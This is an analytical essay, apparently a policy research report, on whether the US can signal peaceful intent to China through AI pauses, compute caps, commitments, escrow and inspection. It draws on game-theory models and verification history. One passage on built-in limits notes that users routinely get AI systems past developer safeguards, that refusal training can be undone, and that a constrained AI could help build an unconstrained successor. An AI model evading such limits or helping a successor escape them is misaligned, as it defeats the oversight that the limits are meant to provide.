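In Kydd's game, a loss in the first round is permanent. But a state that pauses AI research can restart it and may win back some of what it lost. The following extension, which is not part of the published model, keeps the same payoffs and adds r, the share of the loss that the state can recover. A state that its rival exploits in the first round now loses (1 − r)α instead of α.

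For a greedy state, mimicry still costs α if the rival is benign, because it still passes up the same gain from exploitation. But it costs only (1 − r)α if the rival is greedy. The expected reward is still 2t. The greedy state therefore refuses when tα + (1 − r)(1 − t)α ≥ 2t, which gives the minimum:

α ≥ 2t / [t + (1 − r)(1 − t)]

A benign state still expects to gain t(α + 2), but its expected loss falls to (1 − r)(1 − t)α. This gives the maximum:

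α ≤ 2t / [(1 − r)(1 − t) − t]

If the bottom of the second fraction is zero or negative, there is no maximum, and a benign state will accept a step of any size. With trust at 0.2, the results are these:

| Recoverable share (r) | Smallest step a greedy state refuses | Largest step a benign state accepts | Lasting loss if the rival exploits the smallest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
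| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | No maximum | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | No maximum | 0 |

A reversible step can therefore still separate greedy states from benign ones, but a state must give up more by taking it, because being able to undo the step protects a greedy state too. If the whole loss is recoverable, a greedy state that mimics a benign one misses only the chance to exploit a benign rival. The first step must then put at least twice as much at stake as the second, whatever the level of trust.

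A first step is unlikely to be larger than the agreement it is meant to lead to, so α should not exceed 1. Under that limit, at a trust of 0.2, a separating step can be at most 75% recoverable. The cautious step described earlier, with 5% at stake (α = 0.05) and 80% of any loss recoverable, is too small to separate. At 80% recovery, α would have to be at least 1.11, more than twenty times as large.

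Still, reversibility helps a benign state overall. If its rival exploits it, a benign state permanently loses 0.5 whether it took a permanent step with an α of 0.5 or a half-recoverable step with an α of 1. But with trust at 0.2, the larger step leaves a greedy mimic worse off by 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the smaller one. The larger step also doubles the benign state's expected net gain, from 0.1 to 0.2. If a state can undo a step, it should therefore take a bigger one.

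These results depend on several assumptions. Both kinds of state must be able to recover the same share of a loss, and both must know in advance how large it is. Recovery must come before the second round and cause no further loss. Each state must see whether the other held back.

The extension also assumes that the exploiter keeps its full gain. This is plausible if China used an American pause to build a better model, because it would still have that model after the pause ended. It is less plausible if all that matters is who leads, because the United States would erase China's gain by regaining its lead. In that case, a greedy state would give up less by holding back, so the minimum would be higher than the table shows.

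The closest published idea is probably Quek's reducible costs, which a sender can offset later by keeping its word. The recoverable share differs because a state recovers its loss after the rival has betrayed it.

### A pause with a plan to resume

The AI Futures Project's proposal of December 2026 is a reversible first step of this kind. Lifland's proposed pause would cover all AI research and development, so it would give up much more than Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run. Other research continues during that delay, and Lifland expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities very little.

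The pause is meant to lead to a much larger agreement, and Lifland gives two models for it. In "Plan A", the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. "Plan S" is the treaty that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. It would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely, and would take effect in stages.

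The size of the pause as a first step depends on how one values it. If the stakes were proportional to time, a one-year pause before a delay of about 13 years would have an α of roughly 0.08, far below the minimum of 0.40 for a permanent step when trust is 0.2. But the American lead is at most about a year, so a rival that raced through the pause might eliminate it. That could be most of what the United States would lose if China broke the longer agreement, in which case α would be close to 1 and a permanent step would be too dangerous. Nobody knows which estimate is more accurate, so the pause could be much too small or much too large a first step.

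*Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a reason to favour the lower estimate. If the main American advantage is computing power, the United States can safely slow its research while it continues to deploy AI. But an American government that wanted to dominate China could do the same, because it would keep its computing lead, so the slowdown may not be convincing evidence of peaceful intent.

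If talks failed, Lifland would have the United States resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while finding other ways to slow China down. For a pause of a given size, the option to resume weakens the signal. Suppose again that trust is 0.2. A permanent pause with an α of 0.5 would separate benign governments from greedy ones. If half of the loss were recoverable, the minimum α needed to separate them would rise to 0.67, so a greedy government would have reason to pause at 0.5 too. But the option to resume would also make a pause with an α of 1 acceptable to a benign government, while a greedy one would still refuse it. The option is therefore a good argument for a large pause but a poor one for a small pause.

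The right to resume also doesn't guarantee that a country can recover its position. A LessWrong post, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, warns that an ineffective pause could use up both a country's lead and its political will to pause again. More chips might also have accumulated during the pause, so AI would advance faster once work restarted. These losses are a reason to be careful with pauses, but they also give a pause with an exit some value as evidence of peaceful intent. If the United States could resume exactly where it left off, a greedy government would lose much less by pausing.

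A state will probably find it harder to recover from a long pause than from a short one, and it cannot recover at all once a rival has reached a decisive capability. If the state is vulnerable to attack or coercion while it is behind, that temporary danger may also matter more than the lasting loss.

There is a similar debate about exits from pauses by individual companies. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, objects to companies or countries stopping on their own with no plan for what to do if the race continues. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that this is the weakest version of the idea and defends a pause that ends if others do not follow. The company would keep its staff and move them to safety research and products. For a state, the same arrangement would raise the recoverable share, with the mixed effects described above.

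Irving also points out that a company with a conditional pause has to act on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding. Governments would have the same difficulty if, for example, China slowed some projects but continued others, or asked for more time. If Washington alone decides when talks have failed, a greedy American government could pause, wait for China to slow down, and then declare failure when it was most advantageous. Beijing would have to consider this when judging the pause, and might give it more weight if Washington named in advance the events that would end it, such as a Chinese training run above a certain size.

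Lifland's plan also differs from Kydd's game because the United States moves first. Suppose the pause convinced Beijing that the United States was benign. A greedy Chinese government would then be certain that it had a benign rival to betray, so t would be 1 in its own decision. If it expected Washington to take a matching pause as a good sign, it would match any pause with an α below 2 and wait for the larger agreement. The American pause could thus reassure China without revealing much about China's intentions.

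Finally, a state can show "seriousness" without showing that it is benign. An American government that feared losing control of its own AI might pause even if it still hoped to dominate China later. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that observers often cannot tell which concern motivated a cooperative act, and that models that leave out shifts in power make reassurance look easier than it is. Beijing might correctly conclude that Washington was frightened of AI and ready to negotiate about it. That could be enough to start talks, but China would still not know what the United States would do with its computing lead once the fear had passed.

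## The case that no step is both safe and convincing

Pessimists about reassurance doubt that real governments can find the kind of step Kydd describes. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can show peaceful motives by changing its armed forces, but the changes that would convince a rival usually leave the state more vulnerable. Montgomery allows one exception, when others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and neither kind has the advantage.

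### When weapons reveal motives

Suppose a government can spend its military budget on bombers or on air defences, and everyone can see which it buys. If bombers have the advantage, perhaps because they can destroy an enemy's aircraft on the ground, a benign state that buys only air defences gives its rival good reason to believe it is peaceful, but makes itself less secure.

If air defences have the advantage, they are the better purchase for almost every state, so most greedy states buy them too. Buying them therefore reveals little, and a benign state would need to make a much larger concession to prove its motives. Yoder agrees that only the most aggressive states would reveal themselves in these conditions. If neither weapon has the advantage, a benign state loses nothing by buying only air defences, but a greedy state that did so would lose its means of conquest.

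An advantage for defence does not make reassurance easier, but it probably does make everyone safer. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and small arsenals are enough to keep the peace. A state in that position has less need to prove its motives, even though it cannot easily do so.

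When others cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, a state can show restraint only by having fewer of both, which weakens its defences. Yoder points out that this may also expose the state to enemies it was not trying to reassure.

### Whether AI separates defence from attack

AI does badly on the first half of Montgomery's condition because the same training run can produce a model that finds software flaws, which the owner can repair or an enemy can exploit. According to Patell and Guest, even a model that cannot design weapons may speed up research in general, and an army could turn the resulting discoveries into weapons. To rule this out, a state might have to keep its AI away from much useful science.

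A training pause or a compute cap is therefore more like a cut in all arms than a switch from bombers to air defences. If the United States stopped training better models, it would have weaker tools for both attacking Chinese networks and protecting its own.

The balance between attack and defence is harder to judge, and may differ by field. *Deception and Detection* (2026) argues that AI strengthens cyber defence more than cyber attack. That would help stability, but Beijing could then infer little about American intentions from heavy American spending on AI for cyber defence, because a government planning to attack would also want to secure its own networks first.

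States might be able to build the missing distinction into the weapons themselves. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent their owner from striking first. A rival would need to know that nobody could remove the limits, that most of the arsenal had them, and that neither side could fool the weapons about whether an attack had begun. A simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself over the rival's territory, would be easier to check because the missile only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest consider all of this speculative.

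### When nobody is sure who has the advantage

Governments may also disagree about how much AI favours attack. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) shows that such doubt can stop two states from cooperating even when each is certain the other is trustworthy.

In their model, each state makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how strong defence is. If defence is weak, racing is better whatever the rival does. If defence is strong, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Suppose that when defence is strong, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, and holding back alone is worth 0. A state will then hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

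A state that believes defence is very weak will race. Another state may believe defence is just strong enough to make restraint worth considering. It thinks its rival's estimate of defence is equally likely to be lower or higher than its own, and a rival with a lower estimate will race. The rival therefore has at most a 50% chance of holding back, so this state races too. The same reasoning applies to a state with a slightly higher estimate, and so on, until every state races however strong it believes defence to be. Talking beforehand often makes no difference, and if only one state can send messages, they never change the outcome.

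The argument works only if racing is fairly safe. Suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 0 instead of 2, because the racer might lose control of its own AI. A state would then hold back if it thought its rival was at least 40% likely to do the same. The one-half chance in the previous paragraph is above that threshold, so cooperation becomes possible. Two governments that take the dangers of AI seriously should therefore find restraint easier than two that worry only about each other.

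### Why intentions stay hidden

Other pessimists doubt that any behaviour can reveal a state's intentions. *The Gathering Storm* (Mearsheimer, 2010) argues that observers cannot verify intentions the way they can count weapons, because intentions exist only in the minds of a state's leaders. Nobody can know who will run a country's foreign policy in five or ten years. A weak state's good behaviour is also poor evidence, because the state could not do much harm if it tried.

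Mearsheimer was writing about China's armed forces in 2010, but the last point also applies to a country that is behind in AI, and the reverse should apply to the country that is ahead. Yoder observes that states probably reveal their preferences at the height of their power, when others constrain them least. All else equal, an American pause would therefore be better evidence of American intentions than a Chinese pause would be of Chinese intentions.

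The political scientist Sebastian Rosato goes further in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief. He argues that even if observers knew a state's goals, they would not know its plans, because a state that wants only security might decide that eliminating its rivals is the safest course. A peaceful state may also hide its peacefulness to deter attack. A benign government might therefore refuse to pause AI in order to look tough, which is a problem for any test that sorts states into benign and greedy.

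Rosato has held to this view. According to its publisher, his 2021 book argues that the United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other even at the end of the Cold War. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) concludes that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always respond by competing.

These arguments are strongest against the claim that a state can be certain of another's intentions. Mearsheimer writes that states can never have such certainty, which is surely true, but reassurance does not require it. In Kydd's game, a trust of one half is enough. Slenzok (2025) argues in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism?* that the assumption of uncertain intentions is either untenable or too weak to support Mearsheimer's theory, depending on how one reads it. *Understanding the Challenge of China’s Rise* argues that uncertainty about intentions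 does not make them unknowable.

The objection is stronger for present intentions than for future ones, especially if a future government has far more power than any before it.

### A prize worth any sacrifice

Patell and Guest divide this worry into two problems that advanced AI makes worse. They call the first the power shift problem. A signal has to show a rival how a state would behave after gaining a decisive advantage, but the state sends it beforehand, while other countries still constrain its behavior. The advantage may also be so valuable that a greedy state would make almost any sacrifice now to gain it.

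An example based on their model shows how badly sunk costs can fail as a signal. Suppose the United States is on its way to a decisive advantage, and China will start a preventive war unless it sees a convincing signal. The war would cost each country 20. A greedy American government would gain 100 by using its advantage against China, while a benign one would gain nothing. The signal is a payment that the United States cannot recover. (The numbers are illustrative.)

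| Size of the payment | Benign government pays | Greedy government pays | Either government refuses | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | +90 | −20 | Both |
| 30 | −30 | +70 | −20 | Only the greedy one |
| 130 | −130 | −30 | −20 | Neither |

A benign government will give up at most 20 and a greedy one at most 120 (the losses from the war plus the prize), so any sacrifice large enough to deter the greedy government would also deter the benign one. A sacrifice between 20 and 120 would be a sign of greed, so a larger sacrifice could be worse evidence of peaceful intent than a small one.

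Instalment costs have the same defect, since the state owes them whether or not it attacks. They may be even weaker signals in practice because, as Patell and Guest note, sums that look enormous today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer.

The result depends heavily on the threat of war. Suppose China would respond to an American refusal by racing rather than attacking. A benign American government values the race at −10 because of its expense and danger. A greedy one values it at 50, because it sees a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100. Suppose also that a pause reduces either government's payoff by 5 and lowers the greedy one's chance of winning to 40%. The benign government prefers to pause, because −5 is better than −10. The greedy government races, because it would get 35 by pausing and 50 by racing.

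In this version the pause distinguishes the two governments because it takes away part of what the greedy one wants. The greedy government would also pause if doing so slowed China enough to raise its own chance of winning above 55%, or if the alternative were war, since a payoff of 35 is much better than −20. A pause is better evidence of peaceful intent when Beijing would otherwise race than when it is threatening to attack, because a serious enough threat gives even a greedy government good reason to behave well for a while.

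### Leaders who change

Patell and Guest call their second difficulty the type shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that a benign state stays benign, but a state's leaders and their aims can change. Beijing might also expect American aims to become more aggressive as the United States neared dominance.

Suppose Beijing is certain that the present American government is benign, but sees some chance, p, that the United States will be greedy by the time it has a decisive advantage. China would then lose V, compared with a cost of c for a preventive war now. It holds off only if its expected loss from waiting is no greater than the cost of war:

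p × V ≤ c, or p ≤ c / V

If China would lose 20 from war and 80 from American domination, it can tolerate a p of up to 25%. At 30%, its expected loss from waiting is 24, so it would attack even though it fully trusts the government now in office.

The limit rises with the harm a war would do. If China would lose 60 in a war between nuclear powers, it could tolerate a p of 75%. But a government that thinks its country's survival is at stake may also put V far higher. Patell and Guest warn that such a government might accept even the risk of nuclear war.

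They suggest that regular diplomacy can help, because each new government can renew the last one's assurances. A single pause of a few months cannot do this, because it is evidence mainly about the leaders who ordered it. A compute cap kept by several successive governments would be better evidence, but a rival would have to wait years for it.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

The argument so far assumes China is sure that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States will get one. Patell and Guest expect real governments to be less sure of both, and perhaps also unsure that the United States would want to use such an advantage against them. Even moderate doubts can make a large difference.

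Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 70% chance that the United States is about to get one. The chance of both is 42%. With the same losses of 20 and 80, China holds off as long as it thinks the chance that the United States would exploit the advantage is no more than about 60% (20 / [0.42 × 80]). The limit was 25% when China was certain of both. American reassurance that would have been too weak then could easily be enough here.

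If Beijing expects to catch up within a few years, it may need to trust American restraint only until then.

### Signalling while power shifts

Research on rising powers is similarly mixed. A greedy state that is gaining strength has an especially strong incentive to pose as benign, because its rivals will be less able to stop it later. But Yoder cites formal models in which signals still carry enough information to avert all-out preventive war between states with compatible aims. In the same models, when the shift in power is large, often no signal can fully separate benign states from greedy ones, and the states still suffer damaging conflict short of war.

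A state that is falling behind can learn more from a rising rival's good behaviour if it holds the rival back somewhat, however well the rival behaves. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models this strategy of limited containment. Suppose a greedy rising state can seize something worth 4 now, or cooperate and seize something worth 10 later. It will cooperate and wait. If containment reduces the later prize to 3, it does better to take the 4 immediately, which reveals its aims. A benign rising state wants neither prize and keeps cooperating, so the state that is falling behind can trust its cooperation more.

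In AI, China might keep developing its own chips and models at a moderate pace whatever the United States did. A greedy American government would then have less to gain by lulling China with a pause, so a pause would be more convincing. But Washington could see the Chinese programme as preparation for a race. Yoder also describes the opposite approach, in which the weakening state withdraws from a region and watches what the rising state does with its new freedom. In AI, the weakening state could relax export controls to test its rival, but that would be hard to undo if the rival failed the test.

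The ability to do limited harm may help too. Schram and Yoder argue in *Putting Yourself Out There* that rivals who can do moderate harm to each other can avoid larger conflicts and give more credible assurances.

Haynes and Yoder, in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, find that honest signalling becomes easier when neither state knows what the other would count as cooperation, because a state that wants to deceive its rival cannot be sure which behaviour the rival would welcome. This finding might apply to publishing a model's weights, which Beijing could see either as sharing or as an attempt to spread American technology. It applies less well to a pause, because almost any rival would prefer the leading state to slow down, and a greedy leading state knows that.

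Together, the models support partial reassurance more than the claim that reassurance is impossible. But a reassured rival may still race. In the example with doubts, China would refrain from war if it put the chance that the United States was benign at 40% or more. In Kydd's game, it would accept the larger agreement only if it put that chance at 50% or more. At 45%, China would not go to war, but it would not agree to a compute cap either.

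Partial reassurance may also become less adequate as AI improves. If new systems convinced China that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, the trust needed to prevent war would rise from about 40% to 75%. An American government that China trusted at 60% would go from being safe to being in danger of attack, even if its intentions had not changed.

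## The case for binding and inspecting instead of reading motives

Partial reassurance depends on a guess about a rival's motives, and a wrong guess becomes more dangerous as AI improves. A government can rely less on that guess by making betrayal unprofitable, or by ensuring it would notice a betrayal in time to respond. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if monitoring is good enough for each side to catch cheating at once and respond, they do not need to trust each other, and it does not matter whether either is greedy.

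Mimicry then matters much less, because a greedy state that joins an agreement only to look peaceful does little harm as long as it has to keep the agreement.

### Commitments that are costly to break

Patell and Guest model a public commitment as a penalty that a state incurs only if it breaks its word. Suppose, as before, that a greedy American government would gain 100 by using a decisive advantage against China. If the penalty is 120, attacking would leave that government 20 worse off, so it holds back. If the penalty is only 60, it would still gain 40 by attacking, so the commitment gives China no reason to feel safer.

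When the penalty for breaking the commitment is large enough, benign and greedy governments both make it and keep it. China learns nothing about which kind it faces, but it is safe with either. The commitment would distinguish the two only if a greedy government preferred immediate war to holding an advantage it could not use, perhaps because it expected China to catch up.

A state that keeps its word loses little except some freedom to change its mind, though Brundage thinks some governments may find that loss unacceptable. If it breaks its word, voters and foreign governments can punish it, but the penalty would probably be far smaller than the gain from a decisive advantage. New laws could raise the penalty. For example, Congress could require the president to consult it before using force. The wording would matter, because a 2014 bill of this kind covered only combat operations that involved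 members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a first strike with AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition. A later Congress could also repeal the law.

### Assets in escrow

With an escrow, a state that breaks its word also forfeits assets that an independent third party holds. In Patell and Guest's model, the state also loses those assets if its rival starts a war anyway.

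| What happens | US result with a commitment that costs 120 to break | US result with 120 in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps its word and China holds back | 0 | 0 |
| A greedy US government uses its advantage against China | −20 | −20 |
| China starts a preventive war anyway | −20 | −140 |

For a benign state, escrow is therefore free if it works and very expensive if it fails.

It is also unclear when the United States should get its assets back. If the date is fixed, a greedy government could wait for it and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over, while Americans keep using them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a betrayal. The United States could not undo this arrangement alone, so it would have to trust the host as well as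 its rival. A greedy government might also try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

A penalty could instead be automatic. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a milder version. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish a powerful state. But a false alarm could cripple a country that had kept its word, and an enemy might try to cause one.

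### Limits built into AI systems

A state could also try to make betrayal impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American developers might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to dominate another country, or that has them but refuses to use them whatever its operator asks. If China were certain of such a limit, it would no longer need to worry about American motives.

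Nobody can yet build a limit this reliable. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. An AI system that respects the limit might also help build a successor that does not. Preventing this would mean keeping some behaviour unchanged across many generations of AI, which could lock in bad rules and make mistakes harder to correct.

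Chips that enforce limits on their own use might be harder to tamper with, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the most flexible designs could take several years to develop. A state that accepted such limits would give up useful science along with weapons, but would face no penalty for evading them unless someone caught it. China would also need to know that the United States had no secret system without the limits, so even a perfect technical guarantee would require some inspection of data centres.

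### How much monitoring an agreement needs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models when two rivals would pay for enough inspection to sustain a joint pause. Under the pause, a leading country and a follower six months behind it stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race, because racing costs more and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A country that secretly advances while its rival waits gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6.

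Both countries in this game are greedy, since each would rather exploit the other's restraint than share in it. They can still cooperate because each prefers a joint pause to a race, and because monitoring may expose a cheat. If it does so in time, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets only the race payoff of 1.0. Let q be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating is then worth 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q), which is no better than complying when:

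q ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32

A one-in-three chance of getting caught is therefore enough to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a secret programme in the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause. Enough monitoring to have a 32% chance of finding it in that time costs each country about 0.86. Each gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so both would pay for the monitoring. In general, cooperation can last as long as each country gains at least as much from the joint pause as it spends on the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

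Deterrence of this kind leaves a large risk, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring, which would lower each one's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that thinks its survival is at stake might not be content with knowing that its rival can expect to do worse by cheating.

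Motives still matter for designing inspections. Inspectors do not have to know whether a state is greedy, but the people who design the inspections need some idea of how much a greedy state would gain by secretly advancing. If that were worth 10 instead of 3.2, perhaps because a government hoped to dominate its rival permanently, deterring it would take an 83% chance of detection. At Gan's baseline cost, the countries would pay for that much monitoring only if they had about 32 months to respond.

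### Why the time to respond shrinks

During Gan's pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue to install chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A programme that cheats in the second year starts with the same AI as one that cheats on the first day, but with far more chips. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. To keep the same chance of detecting it in that shorter time, the two countries must buy more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

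| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | Never |
| Two months needed to restart after a warning | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer, so each country gains more by keeping the agreement. Each is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. In the half-cost case, cooperation holds for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up.

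Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. In the model, the time to respond shrinks only because the countries' computing power grows, and that reason applies more generally. It bears on the choice between a training pause and a compute cap, because an agreement that also stopped the growth in chips could last longer than one that stopped only research.

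An agreement is harder to sustain when the two sides are nearly equal. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline cost of monitoring, though one could at half that cost. American export controls on chips may therefore make a joint pause easier to police, even though Beijing sees them as hostile.

Fear of AI can also weaken an agreement. In the example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. In Gan's underlying scenario, the chance is 80%, so the leader would rather let cheating continue than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to respond therefore becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

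### A full treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows what inspection might involve. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, presented the paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

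The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that amount. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

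The treaty also restricts research. Better methods have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, and ordinary home computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. The coalition would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

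A country under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Any country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over. In a commentary on the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest making withdrawal harder, for instance with switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

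A state that keeps its word would lose far more under this treaty than under any of the other arrangements. The United States would give up its lead, AI companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspectors might learn secrets. A state that cheated would risk losing its data centres. The treaty is also very hard to undo. Under Lifland's plan, a government could restart its AI research if talks failed, but a government that left this treaty would have few chips to restart with. That protects the other members from a sudden exit, but it also gives a cautious government good reason not to join.

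The draft treaty lets countries keep their existing chips, so one that openly broke it might build superintelligence quickly. Gan's model helps explain this weakness. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They let countries keep the chips so that people could continue to use today's AI, and they rely on good monitoring and a firm response to make up for the shorter warning.

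Their first steps are much smaller. In one possible path they describe, the American and Chinese leaders begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Each country starts to track its chips and publishes limited information about them. Later, the two countries exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and the location of their data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. They don't negotiate limits or test ways to check them until the third stage.

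### What inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman explain why states so rarely reach such agreements. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, without also revealing things that give the inspecting country a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection can do both. Their model implies that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, two states could always make a deal, even if one of them could quickly build a decisive weapon by cheating.

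Iraq under Saddam Hussein had ended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow the government. Since inspectors could not see everything, other governments still suspected that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors to check.

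The 1963 test ban that followed Kennedy's announcement left out underground tests, partly because instruments could not always tell them from earthquakes. A complete ban would have required on-site inspections. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while the United States asked for seven.

Data centres are in some ways easier to check than underground tests, because they are large and use a lot of electricity. But one data centre may serve paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley warns that an inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works. Better tools may not solve this problem, because an AI system that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is probably also good at extracting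 secrets from the same records. A country that expects this will share less, and its rival will then demand more. Daley wants monitoring systems to report only whether a country is complying, in a form that country can check, but doubts that anyone has shown this would work against a determined government.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on Vaynman's work with Tristan Volpe to argue that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's military and civilian uses are hard to separate and it is built into so much else. It is more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, which could be monitored without an ideal balance between openness and security. Governments may also accept more intrusion as they become more afraid. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states were less willing to accept burdensome inspection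 for AI than for nuclear weapons, but that this might change as the dangers became more pressing.

Gan's monitoring cost covers money and other resources but not the loss of secrets. If exposing secrets raised the total cost by about three quarters, neither country would accept the agreement even on its first day.

### Someone still has to move first

The United States and China have no inspection agreement for AI, and most of the devices that would bind them do not exist yet. To change that, one government has to reveal where its chips are, or place some in another country, before it knows its rival will do the same. In Gan's game, both countries may race even when an agreement would work, because neither gains by pausing alone.

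Accepting inspection might itself be a good first signal of peaceful intent, because a state with a secret AI programme would have to give it up or risk exposure, while a state without one would lose only its other secrets. But a greedy state that had not yet started such a programme could accept inspection as easily as a benign one. Refusal would also be weak evidence of hostile intent, since Iraq refused full access even after it had given up its weapons.

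Governments can make the first move less risky by revealing information gradually. Brundage suggests that each side share more as the other does, and points to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to test monitoring tools before governments settle their negotiating positions, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. New leaders or social unrest may also help, because the uncertainty they cause can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*.

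All of this takes time. The international group of scientists that did the preparatory work for verifying a nuclear test ban took two decades, and the American lead in AI is a year at most. If Washington wanted to pause while engineers built the monitoring tools and diplomats negotiated access, it would have to decide how much to risk on Beijing's intentions before it had any way to inspect Chinese data centres.

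Once inspections work, a benign state can be fairly safe without first proving its motives or learning its rival's. Binding limits and inspections can therefore resolve much of the conflict between staying safe and persuading others of peaceful intent for states inside an agreement, but the government that has to take the first step still faces that conflict.

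## What a pause or a compute cap costs, and what it reveals

A government that must act before it can inspect its rival will want to know how much it would lose by taking each possible step. Its rival will want to know whether a greedy government would have lost more by taking the same step. No state appears to have slowed its frontier AI to reassure another, so the best-documented loss is that of a company that slowed down for its own reasons.

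### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident prompted the delay, which Anthropic may extend if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

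*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build and run its models to alignment, security and monitoring.

Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a government agency lengthen it.

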